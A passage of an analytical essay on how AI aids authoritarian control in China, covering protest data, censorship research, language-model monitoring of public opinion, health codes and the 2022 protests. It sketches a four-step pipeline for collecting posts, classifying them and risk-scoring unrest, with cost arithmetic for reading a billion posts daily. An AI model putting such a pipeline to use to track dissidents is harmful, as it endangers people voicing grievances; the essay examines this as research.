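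They conclude that autocracy and AI can strengthen each other. Unrest leads the police to buy software, the contracts help firms improve it, and better software contains later unrest. If this is right, the cost of control could keep falling without anyone planning it. But the argument depends on better software containing unrest, and their evidence for that step is the least precise.

### Recorded protest rose, then fell

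Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, has run the China Dissent Monitor since June 2022. The Monitor gathers reports of protest from news media, civil society groups and Chinese social media, with help from a machine-learning tool. *China Dissent Monitor Issue 11* counts 5,343 events in 2025, up 44 per cent from 3,704 in 2024. Workers led more than half of the protests in the last three months of 2025, often over unpaid wages.

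The number of recorded events then fell. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026) records 846 events for April to June 2026, 45 per cent fewer than a year earlier. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026) reports in *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* that the latest figure, for July to September, is 948, up from the previous quarter but a third lower than a year earlier. The monitor's total since 2022 has reached 16,845.

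Freedom House attributes much of the fall to censorship. In February 2026 China's internet regulator told social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by half between March and June compared with the year before the campaign. Even before that, censors or users had removed two-thirds of the 2,970 Douyin posts about protests that Freedom House checked from the second half of 2025.

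Censorship probably explains much of the drop, but perhaps not all of it. Several people often post about the same protest, so halving the posts should remove fewer than half of the events. The rise in 2025 is also uncertain, because a better search tool or more people filming protests would increase the count even without more protests. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say with confidence whether there was more protest in 2026 than in 2025.

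The monitor's data also suggest that news reports miss many events. *AI-tocracy* drew about 1,300 events a year from GDELT, of which perhaps 330 were protests. The monitor found 16 times as many events in 2025. The comparison is rough because China's economy had worsened by then and the two sources define events differently. Still, *AI-tocracy* may mainly describe protests that were large or unusual enough to reach the news.

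### How control and protest can both increase

A rise in protest does not refute *AI-tocracy*, in part because the study's unrest data end in 2020 and the monitor started in 2022, a few months before the protests against pandemic controls.

Grievances also grew. Property developers ran out of money and left homes unfinished, and building firms stopped paying their workers. In the latest quarter, construction sites accounted for more than half of workers' protests, according to 吳. Protests over land seizures and forced relocation rose about fivefold between 2023 and 2025. Surveillance can prevent some protests even while the total rises. In a hypothetical case, if these pressures would have doubled the number of protests from 100 to 200 and surveillance prevented 25% of them, there would still be 150.

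Cameras may also do little to stop these protests. An unpaid builder standing on a roof wants officials to know who he is and what his employer owes him. Identifying him does not resolve his grievance, and the police may not want to arrest him if his employer can settle the debt. Someone organising an independent union or a political group has much more to lose from being identified. Facial recognition could therefore suppress political organising while economic protest grows, and researchers would miss this difference if they counted all protests together.

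Surveillance is least useful against protests that have no organiser to identify. Freedom House has recorded at least 30 since 2024 in which hundreds of people protested over harm to a person or, in one case, to animals. In Chongqing in June 2026, dozens gathered outside the home of a man accused of killing adopted cats and dogs. Police detained some of them on the first day, more residents came in response, and the authorities did not end the protest until the fourth day. In Jiangyou in August 2025, police broke up a protest over the bullying of a schoolgirl, and thousands were on the streets that evening. Most of these protesters had probably given the police no earlier reason to watch them.

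None of these protests came close to threatening the regime. Most small protests in China target an employer, a developer or a local government, and the central leadership can even find them useful. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen argues that reports of local unrest help Beijing learn what local officials are hiding, an argument that Beraja and colleagues cite in defence of their data. This argument also matters for durability, because the local police who buy the cameras answer to the officials whom protesters complain about. If the police get better at preventing protests, local leaders look more successful and Beijing loses a source of information about them.

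Even a real fall in local unrest could therefore either lengthen or shorten the regime's life. Beraja and colleagues' data cannot show which, because the same party ruled every prefecture throughout the period.

### Fewer concessions, more targeted arrests

Surveillance also changes how governments respond to discontent. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) describes a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied. If he arrested people at random, he would miss many opponents and anger other people. So he spends money on benefits for everyone, such as schools and clinics, to keep the dissatisfied from joining an uprising. With digital surveillance, he can identify and arrest the committed opponents. The dissatisfied then have no one to organise them, so he can spend less on benefits for everyone.

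Xu studied Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance systems at different times, comparing how each county changed after adoption with how counties without a new system changed over the same period. After adopting surveillance, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. This design accounts for lasting differences between counties, but a local government that expected trouble might have installed a system and planned more arrests at the same time.

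Steinert's East German evidence seems to show the opposite, since counties with more informers per suspect imprisoned fewer people. The two findings are compatible if the police started from different positions. Police who already jail people on vague suspicion can use better information to release the harmless ones or harass them in secret, while police who previously could not find their opponents will use it to arrest more of them.

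China's authorities still use both concessions and repression. The monitor recorded 668 incidents from June to September 2022, and The Diplomat's *Grassroots Protests Are Frequent in Xi Jinping’s China* (2022) reports that protesters got what they asked for in at least 37 of them and met repression in about a quarter. Small business owners now seem to face repression more often. Freedom House found evidence of it, including action by private guards, in 48 per cent of their protests since January 2025, compared with 39 per cent before. That fits Xu's prediction, but a weak economy could produce the same change by leaving local governments with less money for concessions.

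If Xu is right, surveillance eventually gives residents new reasons to complain, because counties that can use it to arrest activists cut public services. Whether this makes a regime fall sooner depends on whether it can arrest enough people to contain the anger, and a study covering only a few years is too short to show this.

### Why better tools for protesters may not help them

Technology also helps protesters, who can use phones to organise quickly and send pictures of police violence around the country. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2021) built a game-theoretic model in which technology helps both sides and the government can act before the opposition mobilises. They conclude that innovation leads to more preventive repression and makes it more likely to succeed.

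A much simpler calculation than theirs illustrates the reason. Let *m* be the probability that an opposition group mobilises if the police leave it alone, and suppose that mobilisation would cost the ruler 1. He can stop the group in advance with probability *r*, at a cost of *r*²/2. His total expected cost is:

*m*(1 − *r*) + *r*²/2

He minimises this by setting *r* equal to *m*, so the more dangerous the group is, the harder he works to stop it. If *m* is 0.5, he stops the group half the time and the chance of mobilisation is 25 per cent. If new phones raise *m* to 0.8, he stops it 80 per cent of the time and the chance of mobilisation falls to 16 per cent, even though the group has better tools.

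This does not hold for every starting point. If phones raised *m* from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance of mobilisation would rise from 16 to 25 per cent. Cheaper prevention helps the ruler in either case. With *m* at 0.5, cutting its cost by a fifth lowers the chance of mobilisation from 25 to about 19 per cent.

Dragu and Lupu use their model to warn that human rights records can be misleading. If a government detains organisers before a demonstration, its police will have fewer crowds to beat, so reports of violence will fall while repression increases. But their argument assumes that a group already exists for the government to find. It applies well to a banned union and much less well to the residents of Chongqing, who protested because the police had detained others.

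### The informants behind the cameras

A facial recognition system compares faces with a list of people, and someone has to decide who goes on the list. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei describes how much of this work Chinese officials still do by hand. Police keep files on people they consider risky, including petitioners, former prisoners and religious believers. Officers visit these people, call them in for talks and watch them more closely before important political dates. Cameras and phone records make them easier to follow, but police often first suspect them because of an informant, a neighbourhood official or an earlier arrest.

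Pei estimated from figures disclosed by about 30 local governments that 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of China's population, or roughly 10 to 15 million people, serve as informants. That is close to the rate in East Germany, where the Stasi had no facial recognition. His estimate is based on a small sample of places, and many informants may report very little. Still, it fits Dimitrov's view that China needs informants despite its cameras. Beraja and colleagues found that police hiring fell, which is compatible with Pei's account because their finding concerns officers on the payroll, not informants.

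The leadership seems to agree that it needs people as well as machines. In Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens* (September 2026), Kevin Slaten, who leads research for the China Dissent Monitor, points to new directives to strengthen community surveillance.

Pei also argues that the way China divides this work protects its leaders from their own police. China spreads surveillance among a political police force, ordinary police stations, the Ministry of State Security and many party and neighbourhood bodies, all coordinated by party committees, whereas East Germany relied on a single ministry. No security chief controls all the information, which makes it harder for one to use it against the leadership. A government that buys the cameras without this organisation can find people it has already identified, but it still has to work out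 whom to look for and how far to trust the agency that names them.

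## Online opinion monitoring in China, from human readers to language models

The Chinese state can use social media to learn about people who aren't on any of its lists. Every day millions of them write, unprompted, about wages, schools, hospitals and officials. Until recently, the state needed very large numbers of human readers to make use of these posts.

### Why censors left complaints online

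In the early 2010s, China's censors were selective and did not delete every complaint they found. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) built software that copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors reached them, then checked which had disappeared. They covered 85 topics over the first half of 2011 and analysed a random sample of 127,283 posts. Censors removed about 13 per cent of all posts, usually within a day.

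To work out what the censors were looking for, King and colleagues picked out 87 bursts, short periods when the number of posts on a topic jumped, and identified the event behind each one. They compared the deletion rate during each burst with the rate at other times. When the event was a protest, or involved people or causes that had led to protests before, the rate was 27 percentage points higher on average during the burst. For government policies it was 1 point lower, and for other news 4 points lower. Censors also deleted pornography and criticism of themselves, but otherwise whether a post attacked the government made little difference to whether they deleted it. For example, after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, crowds in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation. Censors deleted many posts about the rush, even though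 it had nothing to do with the state.

That study missed posts that a website's filters had stopped before publication. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014), the same researchers therefore opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts. They wrote posts supporting and criticising the government, some about current protests or similar events and others about policies or scandals. They assigned the posts to accounts at random, so differences between accounts could not explain the results. Writing about a protest or similar event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, while supporting or criticising the government made no consistent difference.

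King and colleagues suggest that central leaders can learn from open criticism, as from the local protests in Lorentzen's argument, which local officials are angering people. The leaders can then replace those officials and appear responsive. But the experiment doesn't test this motive. Censors may also have left complaints alone because they thought them harmless or had too many to delete.

Censors allow less than these results imply. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, reviews later studies which found that censors also remove criticism unconnected with protest, especially challenges to the Communist Party's right to rule. The February 2026 order against content that "incites negative feelings" could cover many ordinary complaints. If platforms enforce it strictly, the leadership will lose some of the information that King and colleagues thought it valued.

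### What the posts contain

In *Corrupting the Cyber-Commons* (2015), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argued that social media can help autocrats survive, partly because it is a cheap way to learn about preferences that people otherwise hide. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (2017), Qin, Strömberg and Wu examined 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They found millions that discussed protests and even more that alleged corruption. The allegations predicted which individuals would later face corruption charges. Strömberg (2018) reports that protests could also be predicted from social media.

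These findings show what a careful reader could have learned from the posts, but not whether officials learned it. The link with corruption charges suggests that investigators may have found some suspects by reading the posts, but they may equally have been pursuing people already widely known to be corrupt.

Allowing people to talk online also creates a risk for the regime. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, used the rapid growth of Weibo to study how protests and strikes spread between cities from 2009 to 2017. They found that social media had a sizeable effect on this spread, despite strict censorship. A post that warns an official in one city can therefore also encourage a worker in another. Faster monitoring helps the official most if he can respond before the worker does.

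### From analysts to language models

China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, traces the growth of China's "public opinion monitoring" industry to a scandal in 2007. Parents searching for missing children discovered that brick kilns in Shanxi province were holding more than 400 migrant workers, some of them children, in conditions close to slavery. Public anger spread online faster than the authorities could contain it. State media, universities and private firms hired analysts to read the internet and spot stories that might cause trouble for their clients. By 2013 the *People's Daily* website alone expected to earn more than 100 million yuan (16 million dollars) a year from this work, and local governments made up 57 per cent of the industry's clients.

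When a county buys a monitoring service, Beijing can end up less well informed, because the county can use an early warning to silence the person complaining before the complaint reaches Beijing. Police cameras can have the same effect.

Language models can now do much of the analysts' work, in roughly four steps.

1. **Collection.** Software copies posts, articles and videos from chosen sites or accounts.
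2. **Classification.** A model reads each item and assigns it to a subject.
3. **Risk scoring.** The system estimates which subjects could lead to unrest, for example from how quickly posts are multiplying, how angry they are and whether they mention a place to gather.
4. **Reporting.** The model summarises the riskiest subjects and sends an alert to an official, who decides what to do.

The best view of classification comes from a 2025 leak. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter *NetAskari*, found hundreds of gigabytes of data on an unsecured server linked to Baidu, the Chinese search company. Press reports put the number of examples at 133,000. Each example paired an article with the same prompt, or written instruction, for a language model. The prompt described the model as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and told it to place the article in one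 of 38 categories, including sport, culture and politics. The stated purpose was to filter information for public opinion monitoring.

The three highest-priority categories were military matters, current affairs and "social developments", which included social problems, emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods. One article in the data concerned a doctor jailed for fraudulent diagnoses, and another advised families whose relatives Shanghai police had detained without charge. The model sorted articles by subject but did not judge whether they were true. This may suit a censor, since a false rumour can start a protest as easily as a true report, but it would mislead a leader who wanted to know what had happened.

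Evidence about the other steps comes partly from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, which bans accounts that break its rules and publicly describes some of them. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, that mainly wrote comments and cartoons for covert posting abroad. The users also asked for risk assessments of public opinion about protests, petitioners, crowd movements in Shanghai and school bullying, which brought thousands of people onto the streets of Jiangyou in 2025. They asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store them, analyse their videos and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on managing data, but no advice on collecting it for surveillance.

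### What is in use and what is for sale

This evidence does not prove that a Chinese government office was running such a system. China Media Project could not confirm who owned the leaked dataset or whether the categories came from a company or a regulator. OpenAI noticed vocabulary typical of China's police system but could not establish where the users worked.

The accounts in OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) are weaker evidence of use. One user wanted promotional material and project plans for a "probe" that could supposedly scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other foreign platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a "warning model" that would compare travel bookings with police records to track Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority from western China) whom the police considered high-risk. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could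 not verify that any government body had used either tool. These requests show that people expect officials to buy such products, but they are poor evidence that the products work.

There is much better evidence that Chinese platforms use AI for censorship. In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that AI now does much of the censoring and can delete banned material within seconds. The law makes companies responsible for censoring their own users, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built censorship systems that they also sell to smaller firms. But after reviewing more than 100 job advertisements for content censors, Ryan and colleagues concluded that the systems still needed humans for cultural and political judgement, though they expect that need to shrink.

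### What reading costs

Suppose Chinese users write a billion posts a day, each 100 tokens long. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process, and companies usually charge for them by the million. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million, reading 100 billion tokens would cost $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. If one person can read 1,000 posts a day, the same job would take a million readers. Even at $20 a day each, they would cost $20 million a day, 2,000 times as much as the model.

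Running the model could cost much more than this. The leaked prompt repeated its instructions with every article, and if such instructions added 1,000 tokens to each post, the cost would rise to $110,000 a day. If the model also cost ten times as much per token, the total would be $1.1 million a day, still far less than the wages of a million readers.

However, China never employed a million people to read every post. When King and colleagues set up their own Chinese website to learn how censorship worked, the software company advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this they estimated that private firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, in addition to those in government. At 1,000 posts a day each, the censors at private firms could have read at most 7.5 per cent of a billion posts in a day. The main change is therefore that the state can now afford to read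 posts that nobody read before.

In 2013 cheap software could not reliably tell criticism of the government from support for it. Two-thirds of the 100 sites in King and colleagues' experiment held back some posts automatically, mostly by matching keywords. The method was so crude that it held back slightly more posts supporting the government than criticising it, and human censors had to correct the results. By 2019 Ng, Feldman and colleagues could predict from a Weibo post's language alone, with 88.5 per cent accuracy, whether censors would remove it.

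Even a much more accurate system would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose one post in 1,000 is a real threat, and a model catches 95 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other posts. It would flag almost 11 million posts a day, and fewer than one in ten of those would be real threats. Checking them all would take about 11,000 people. The state could instead have a better model reread only the flagged posts. At $10 per million tokens, a hundred times the original price, that would cost about $11,000 a day. If the second model removed nine-tenths of the false alarms, about 2,000 people could check the remaining posts.

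Savings on this scale would hardly affect the total cost of control. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan ($198.5 billion) on "stability maintenance" in 2019. Reading a billion posts a day for a year with the longer prompt, at the original price, would cost about 0.02 per cent of that. Law, a former Hong Kong legislator and an opponent of the Chinese government, says it is unclear whether AI has substantially reduced overall spending.

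### The authoritarian data problem

Low-cost AI monitoring is of little use if it cannot recognise dissent. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression makes AI worse at this, because censorship and fear leave it few examples of dissent to learn from.

Yang tested the argument on Chinese censorship. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) reports that he scored 10 million Weibo posts with a political sensitivity model from a real Chinese social media company. He found that AI was less accurate at censorship where there had been more prior censorship and repression, and that accuracy dropped further in political crises. An earlier summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), explains that people reveal what they really think in a crisis,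 so they write things the system has rarely processed.

Yang then tried two remedies. Giving the system more data from the same censored source made very little difference. Adding posts about similar subjects by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which Chinese censors did not control, improved it significantly, probably because those posts contained language missing from the censored source.

An invented example shows why the timing matters. On a calm day, people write 10,000 dissenting posts and the system misses 10 per cent of them, or 1,000. In a crisis, they write a million and it misses 30 per cent, or 300,000. The error rate triples, but 300 times as many posts get through, just when the regime most wants to stop them.

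The experiment measured how well AI censors posts, which is a different task from estimating public opinion. A censor needs to catch nearly every call to gather in a particular square, whereas an analyst only needs to notice that people in a quiet town have suddenly become angry. If posts about the town rise fiftyfold, an analyst who misses a third of them will still see the change. The data problem therefore probably harms censorship during a crisis more than it harms the first warning of one. It does more harm to long-range forecasting, because discontent that people have not yet expressed produces no rise in posts.

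### How bad data can mislead policy

In a 2018 essay, the writer Yuval Harari suggested that AI might turn the concentration of information from a weakness of authoritarian regimes into a strength. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022. As Farrell summarises their argument, officials distort any figures that affect their careers, and AI trained on distorted figures will repeat the distortion. Wallace had similarly argued in *Juking the Stats* that central leaders use economic statistics as an easy way to judge local officials, which gives those officials a reason to falsify the statistics.

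Farrell and his co-authors also expected errors to reinforce themselves. Suppose two towns are equally discontented, but the police have six human readers watching one and four watching the other. If each reader finds ten angry posts a month, the police will record 60 in the first town and 40 in the second. If they assign next month's readers in proportion to those totals, the first town will get six again and will keep looking more dangerous. Biased AI can cause the same problem in democracies, but journalists, courts and opposition parties there can expose it.

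Language models could break this particular loop, because they are cheap enough for the police to use on every post in both towns, but another loop would remain. Suppose 60 people in a town complain online and the police question several of them. The following month only 20 people complain. A monitoring system will record that discontent has fallen by two-thirds, when it may have risen, and the officials responsible will conclude that questioning people works. As in communist Bulgaria, fewer complaints can mean less trust. An automated report that showed only the falling number would hide this, unless someone had designed it to treat a drop in complaints as a possible warning.

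Farrell describes the claims in the 2022 article as more plausible than proven, and he regards Yang's experiment as the first serious evidence for them. The experiment supports the claim that repression damages data, but it doesn't show that leaders then adopted worse policies, and people outside the Chinese government can't easily observe whether they did.

### Would other data or better models help?

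A regime that lacks data can draw on foreign posts, which helped in Yang's experiment. Yang and Roberts (2023) warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that open societies may in this way be supplying information that improves repressive AI. But people in China often use homophones, puns and coded references that are rare on foreign platforms, and Law cites simulations in which outside data did not fully make up for the bias in domestic data. Foreign posts can still improve a system a good deal without making it as accurate as one trained on candid domestic speech.

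Private messages are another possible source of opinion, and people are probably more candid in them than in public. Chinese platforms already filter some of them. In September 2025, a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing how long people might live. Law reports that a user on the messaging service WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality, which vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. A simple keyword list could have blocked the message, so the incident is not evidence of sophisticated AI. It does show how people can discover that their private messages are monitored, and someone who notices a missing message will be more careful with the next one.

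Self-censorship is already widespread. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) reports a survey of 523 Chinese social media users, 90.4 per cent of whom said they censored themselves at least to some extent. Their reasons included avoiding deletion, account suspension and a police summons. A regime can collect candid private messages only as long as people believe nobody is reading them, and every arrest based on a message weakens that belief.

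More general models may help the most. Yang studied a company's specialised model, but today's language models are trained on text from around the world and can follow written instructions. An official no longer needs thousands of labelled examples to find posts using a new slogan. Once someone has noticed the slogan, the official can explain it to the model in a sentence and search every post for it the same day.

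General models have absorbed some censorship too. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained one version of a program on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and another on the Chinese Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The program represented each word by the words that appeared near it. The two versions associated words such as "democracy" and "freedom" with very different adjectives. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that state-controlled media can shape what current models write. China's rules may add to the effect within the country. According to Ryan and colleagues, a 2025 national standard calls for providers of generative AI services to exclude any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable".

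A slanted model can still be a good censor, however. One that praises Mao Zedong too warmly may easily recognise an insult to him, just as a loyal human censor can. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the data problem. That now looks too pessimistic about recognising what people have written, because a model can learn the language of dissent from foreign text or a short explanation. But Yang is probably right about learning what people think but do not write. For example, a model cannot classify the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in 2022 until someone explains what they mean.

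Both difficulties are greatest among China's minorities, whom Dimitrov also found hardest for the state to reach through informants. Ryan and colleagues report that most commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean too poorly for effective monitoring, and that companies have little reason to improve them for such small markets. The government is therefore paying for models that analyse public opinion in these languages across text, audio and video, and it has begun testing some of them. Such models could help officials follow conversations that few of them can now understand. But many Uyghurs and Tibetans have good reason to fear the police, and once they know that software can analyse their language, they may say less where it could be monitoring them.

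## China's health codes and the protests of 2022

Chinese internet users seldom learn how a monitoring system has classified their posts. During the Covid-19 pandemic, however, health-code software classified the users themselves and displayed the result on their phones as a colour. The colour could determine whether they were allowed to board a train or enter an office, so people noticed mistakes at once.

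### How the codes worked

Hangzhou and Shenzhen had introduced health code apps by mid-February 2020. According to Zhao's *China's Health Code* (2022), a green code let people move around, a yellow one required seven days of quarantine at home and a red one required 14, with some local variations. More than 200 cities were using codes by March, according to TechNode's *We read the technical standards for China's health code* (2020).

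National standards allowed the apps to draw on test results, contact with known cases, temperature checks, people's own reports and phone data showing who had stayed too long in a risky area. Each region decided what counted as high risk and handled complaints itself. In the early months, neither officials nor Ant Financial, which helped build the Hangzhou app, explained in detail how the app classified people. According to The Irish Times' *Coronavirus*, this caused fear and bewilderment among people who had to isolate without knowing why.

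Fixed rules could have produced these colours without any AI, but the codes are still a useful test case because they worked much like a predictive system. They reduced many facts about a person to an estimate of risk, and anyone whose estimate passed a threshold lost some freedom of movement.

### Red codes for bank customers

On 18 April 2022 four small banks in Henan province shut down their online services, and customers could not withdraw their savings. Many travelled or planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, and some intended to protest outside the banking regulator. In June their health codes turned red, although only infected people and their close contacts were supposed to get red codes.

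Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports the official inquiry's finding that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 446 of whom were in Zhengzhou. The others were outside the province and discovered the change when they scanned the city's code from home. One woman said the codes of four relatives registered in her household had also turned red. Two officials in the city's epidemic prevention department had made the decision without authorisation and ordered three others to carry it out, including the director of the party's local stability maintenance department and an employee of the city's data bureau. The authorities removed one of the two from his post, demoted the other and disciplined the remaining three.

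These red codes gave false information about people's health, but officials had targeted likely protesters, because a list of customers with frozen accounts is a good guide to who might protest about them. The codes delayed unrest only briefly, and a protest over the accounts ended in violence that July.

### From a fire in Urumqi to the end of zero-Covid

China's "zero-Covid" policy aimed to stamp out every outbreak, which became much harder in 2022 as the more infectious Omicron variant spread. In the months before the Communist Party's congress that October, up to 300 million people were under some form of lockdown, according to *The A4 Movement* (Thornton, 2023). Days before the congress opened, a lone protester hung banners from Beijing's Sitong Bridge. One began, "We want food, not PCR tests. We want freedom, not lockdowns."

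On 11 November the government relaxed some of the rules, but local officials could not tell how far they were allowed to relax them. The party had disciplined more than 4,000 officials over outbreaks by May, so when cases rose, many went back to locking people down.

On 24 November a fire killed at least ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of the Xinjiang region. Officials had kept the block locked down for more than 100 days, although they classed the area as low-risk. Thornton writes that someone had welded the exits shut from outside, which the local government denied. Students held vigils, and one in Nanjing stood silently with a blank sheet of paper. Over the weekend of 26 and 27 November, crowds in at least 39 cities held vigils and protests, many copying her. Some people in Shanghai called on Xi Jinping to step down. Police later traced participants through phone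 location data, facial recognition cameras, informants and the contacts of people they had already arrested.

The government dismantled most of zero-Covid on 7 December. People no longer needed a negative test to use public transport, and those with mild infections could stay at home instead of going to a quarantine centre.

Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, concludes that Xi probably decided to end the policy at an unannounced meeting on 27 November. One clue is that the *People's Daily* promised to maintain zero-Covid in a front-page commentary that day, but the next day's commentary, under the same pen name, did not mention it. Pei thinks the economy and the failure to contain Omicron mattered more than the protests. The economy had barely grown in the second quarter, manufacturing had been shrinking since August, and government health spending rose by almost 18 per cent over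 the year. In his view, the leadership was already planning a gradual exit, and the protests made it sudden. *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* attributes much of the speed to local governments, which took the December rules as a sign that the policy was over and rushed to reopen sooner than Beijing had planned.

Pei doubts that the protests threatened the party's rule, because they were unorganised and the police could have crushed them quickly. The regime gave up a policy closely tied to its leader and then pursued the protesters.

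### How much did the codes matter?

The protesters mostly objected to lockdowns. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2023) recorded 173 acts of dissent against Covid rules between June and 5 December 2022, more than half of them in November. It assigned 73 protests to the late-November movement, and their most frequent slogan was "End the lockdown". Some people in Shanghai chanted "No health code anymore!", as FairPlanet's *Behind China's white paper protests* reports, but the Sitong Bridge banners complained of tests and lockdowns and did not mention the codes.

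The timing also suggests that the codes did not cause the protests. They had been used for almost three years without provoking a nationwide protest, while the economic slump and the long, simultaneous lockdowns of many cities were new in 2022. One contributor to ChinaFile's *China in Protest*, a collection of experts' comments from the days after the protests, listed the Henan scandal among several abuses that had eroded trust, but called their independent significance "somewhat debatable".

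*What Were the True Demands of the “Blank Paper” Protests?*, a master's thesis by Wan (2025), examined 226 protest incidents along with national surveys from 2021 and 2022. Wan found widespread anger at the arbitrary way officials enforced the rules, but trust in the central government had held up. Some respondents may have overstated their trust, but the protests faded once the policy changed, as one would expect if most people mainly wanted the restrictions lifted.

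The codes themselves were therefore probably a minor cause of the protests. Most of the hardship came from decisions to confine whole buildings and districts, which did not depend on estimates of each resident's risk. But the codes can't be separated entirely from the lockdowns, because officials used them to help enforce quarantine. Their abuse in Henan was also well known.

### The calibration dilemma

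Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, use zero-Covid to illustrate what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Any system that estimates risk needs a threshold above which the authorities act. If they lower it to catch more real opponents, they also punish more harmless people, who then have a grievance. Raising it angers fewer people but means they miss more threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to alternate between the two errors, tightening control before sensitive dates and loosening it after a backlash. They call this "threshold whiplash", and their main example is the reversal of December 2022.

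The example is imperfect because the codes estimated the risk of infection, not of dissent, and because Pei's account suggests that Beijing would have loosened the rules soon even without a backlash. The dilemma could still be real. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI will never remove it, because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and officials distort the data.

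The first reason is that when real threats are rare, even an accurate system flags mostly harmless people. The same arithmetic produces millions of false alarms when a model reads a billion posts. Suppose a million people include 100 real threats, and a system classifies 99 per cent of both the threats and the harmless people correctly. It catches 99 threats, but it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999. Only about one in 100 of the people it flags is a threat.

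A second check can change this arithmetic a great deal, although Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can. Suppose the police run another test on the 10,098 people already flagged, with the same 1 per cent error rate and with errors unrelated to those of the first. It would still flag 98 of the 99 real threats and would clear all but 100 of the 9,999 harmless people. About half of those still flagged would then be real threats, and a third test of the same kind would leave 97 threats and one harmless person. Each extra check misses about one more threat, so a very small trade-off remains.

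This works only if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one check does not make the same mistake more likely in the next. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite a Chinese news report from March 2020 about people who had to quarantine because the phone company China Mobile had got their location wrong. A second program reading the same location record would repeat the mistake. The table shows how much difference it makes if 30 per cent of the false alarms come from faults like this, which every check shares.

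| Checks | Threats caught, out of 100 | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two, independent errors | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| Three, independent errors | 97 | 1 | 99% |
| Two, 30% of false alarms shared | 98 | 3,070 | 3% |
| Three, 30% of false alarms shared | 97 | 3,000 | 3% |

The third check achieves almost nothing if the checks share faults. Two models will also tend to make the same errors when they have learned from the same censored data, or when both treat the same innocent behaviour as suspicious. A journalist who talks to many dissidents may look like an organiser in both her phone records and her messages. Human review can fail too, if the reviewer expects to be punished for clearing someone who later protests. People who pose a real threat can also escape every check for the same reason, such as leaving their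 phones at home.

The police therefore need a different kind of evidence, such as an officer's visit or an informant's report, more than they need another model. Gathering it takes far more labour than running software, but the software has already cut the number of people to check from a million to a few thousand.

The rarity of threats also matters much less once an event has narrowed the search. If police know that 1,000 people were near a protest and that half of them took part, the same 99 per cent accurate system identifies 495 participants and wrongly flags five bystanders. This helps explain how police could trace so many people after the November protests despite failing to prevent them. Some protesters had turned off their devices, worn masks and paid in cash, techniques they had learned from Hong Kong. These precautions support Anastasopoulos and Lian's second argument, that people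 adapt, but they did not protect everyone. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at confirming who a suspect is than at finding unknown opponents in a whole population.

### Why officials accept false alarms

The dilemma also depends on whether false alarms hurt the regime. Jennifer Pan, who wrote the censorship studies with King and Roberts, argues in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that Chinese officials will tolerate many false positives to avoid any false negatives. She said that a backlash came in 2022 because the lockdowns were harming the daily lives of a large share of the population. She is not sure there will be a backlash if surveillance hurts only a few people and most others associate it with less street crime.

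A simple calculation shows why officials might behave this way. Let *p* be the probability that someone is a real threat, *M* what an official loses by missing a threat, and *F* what he loses by flagging a harmless person. He does best to flag anyone for whom:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

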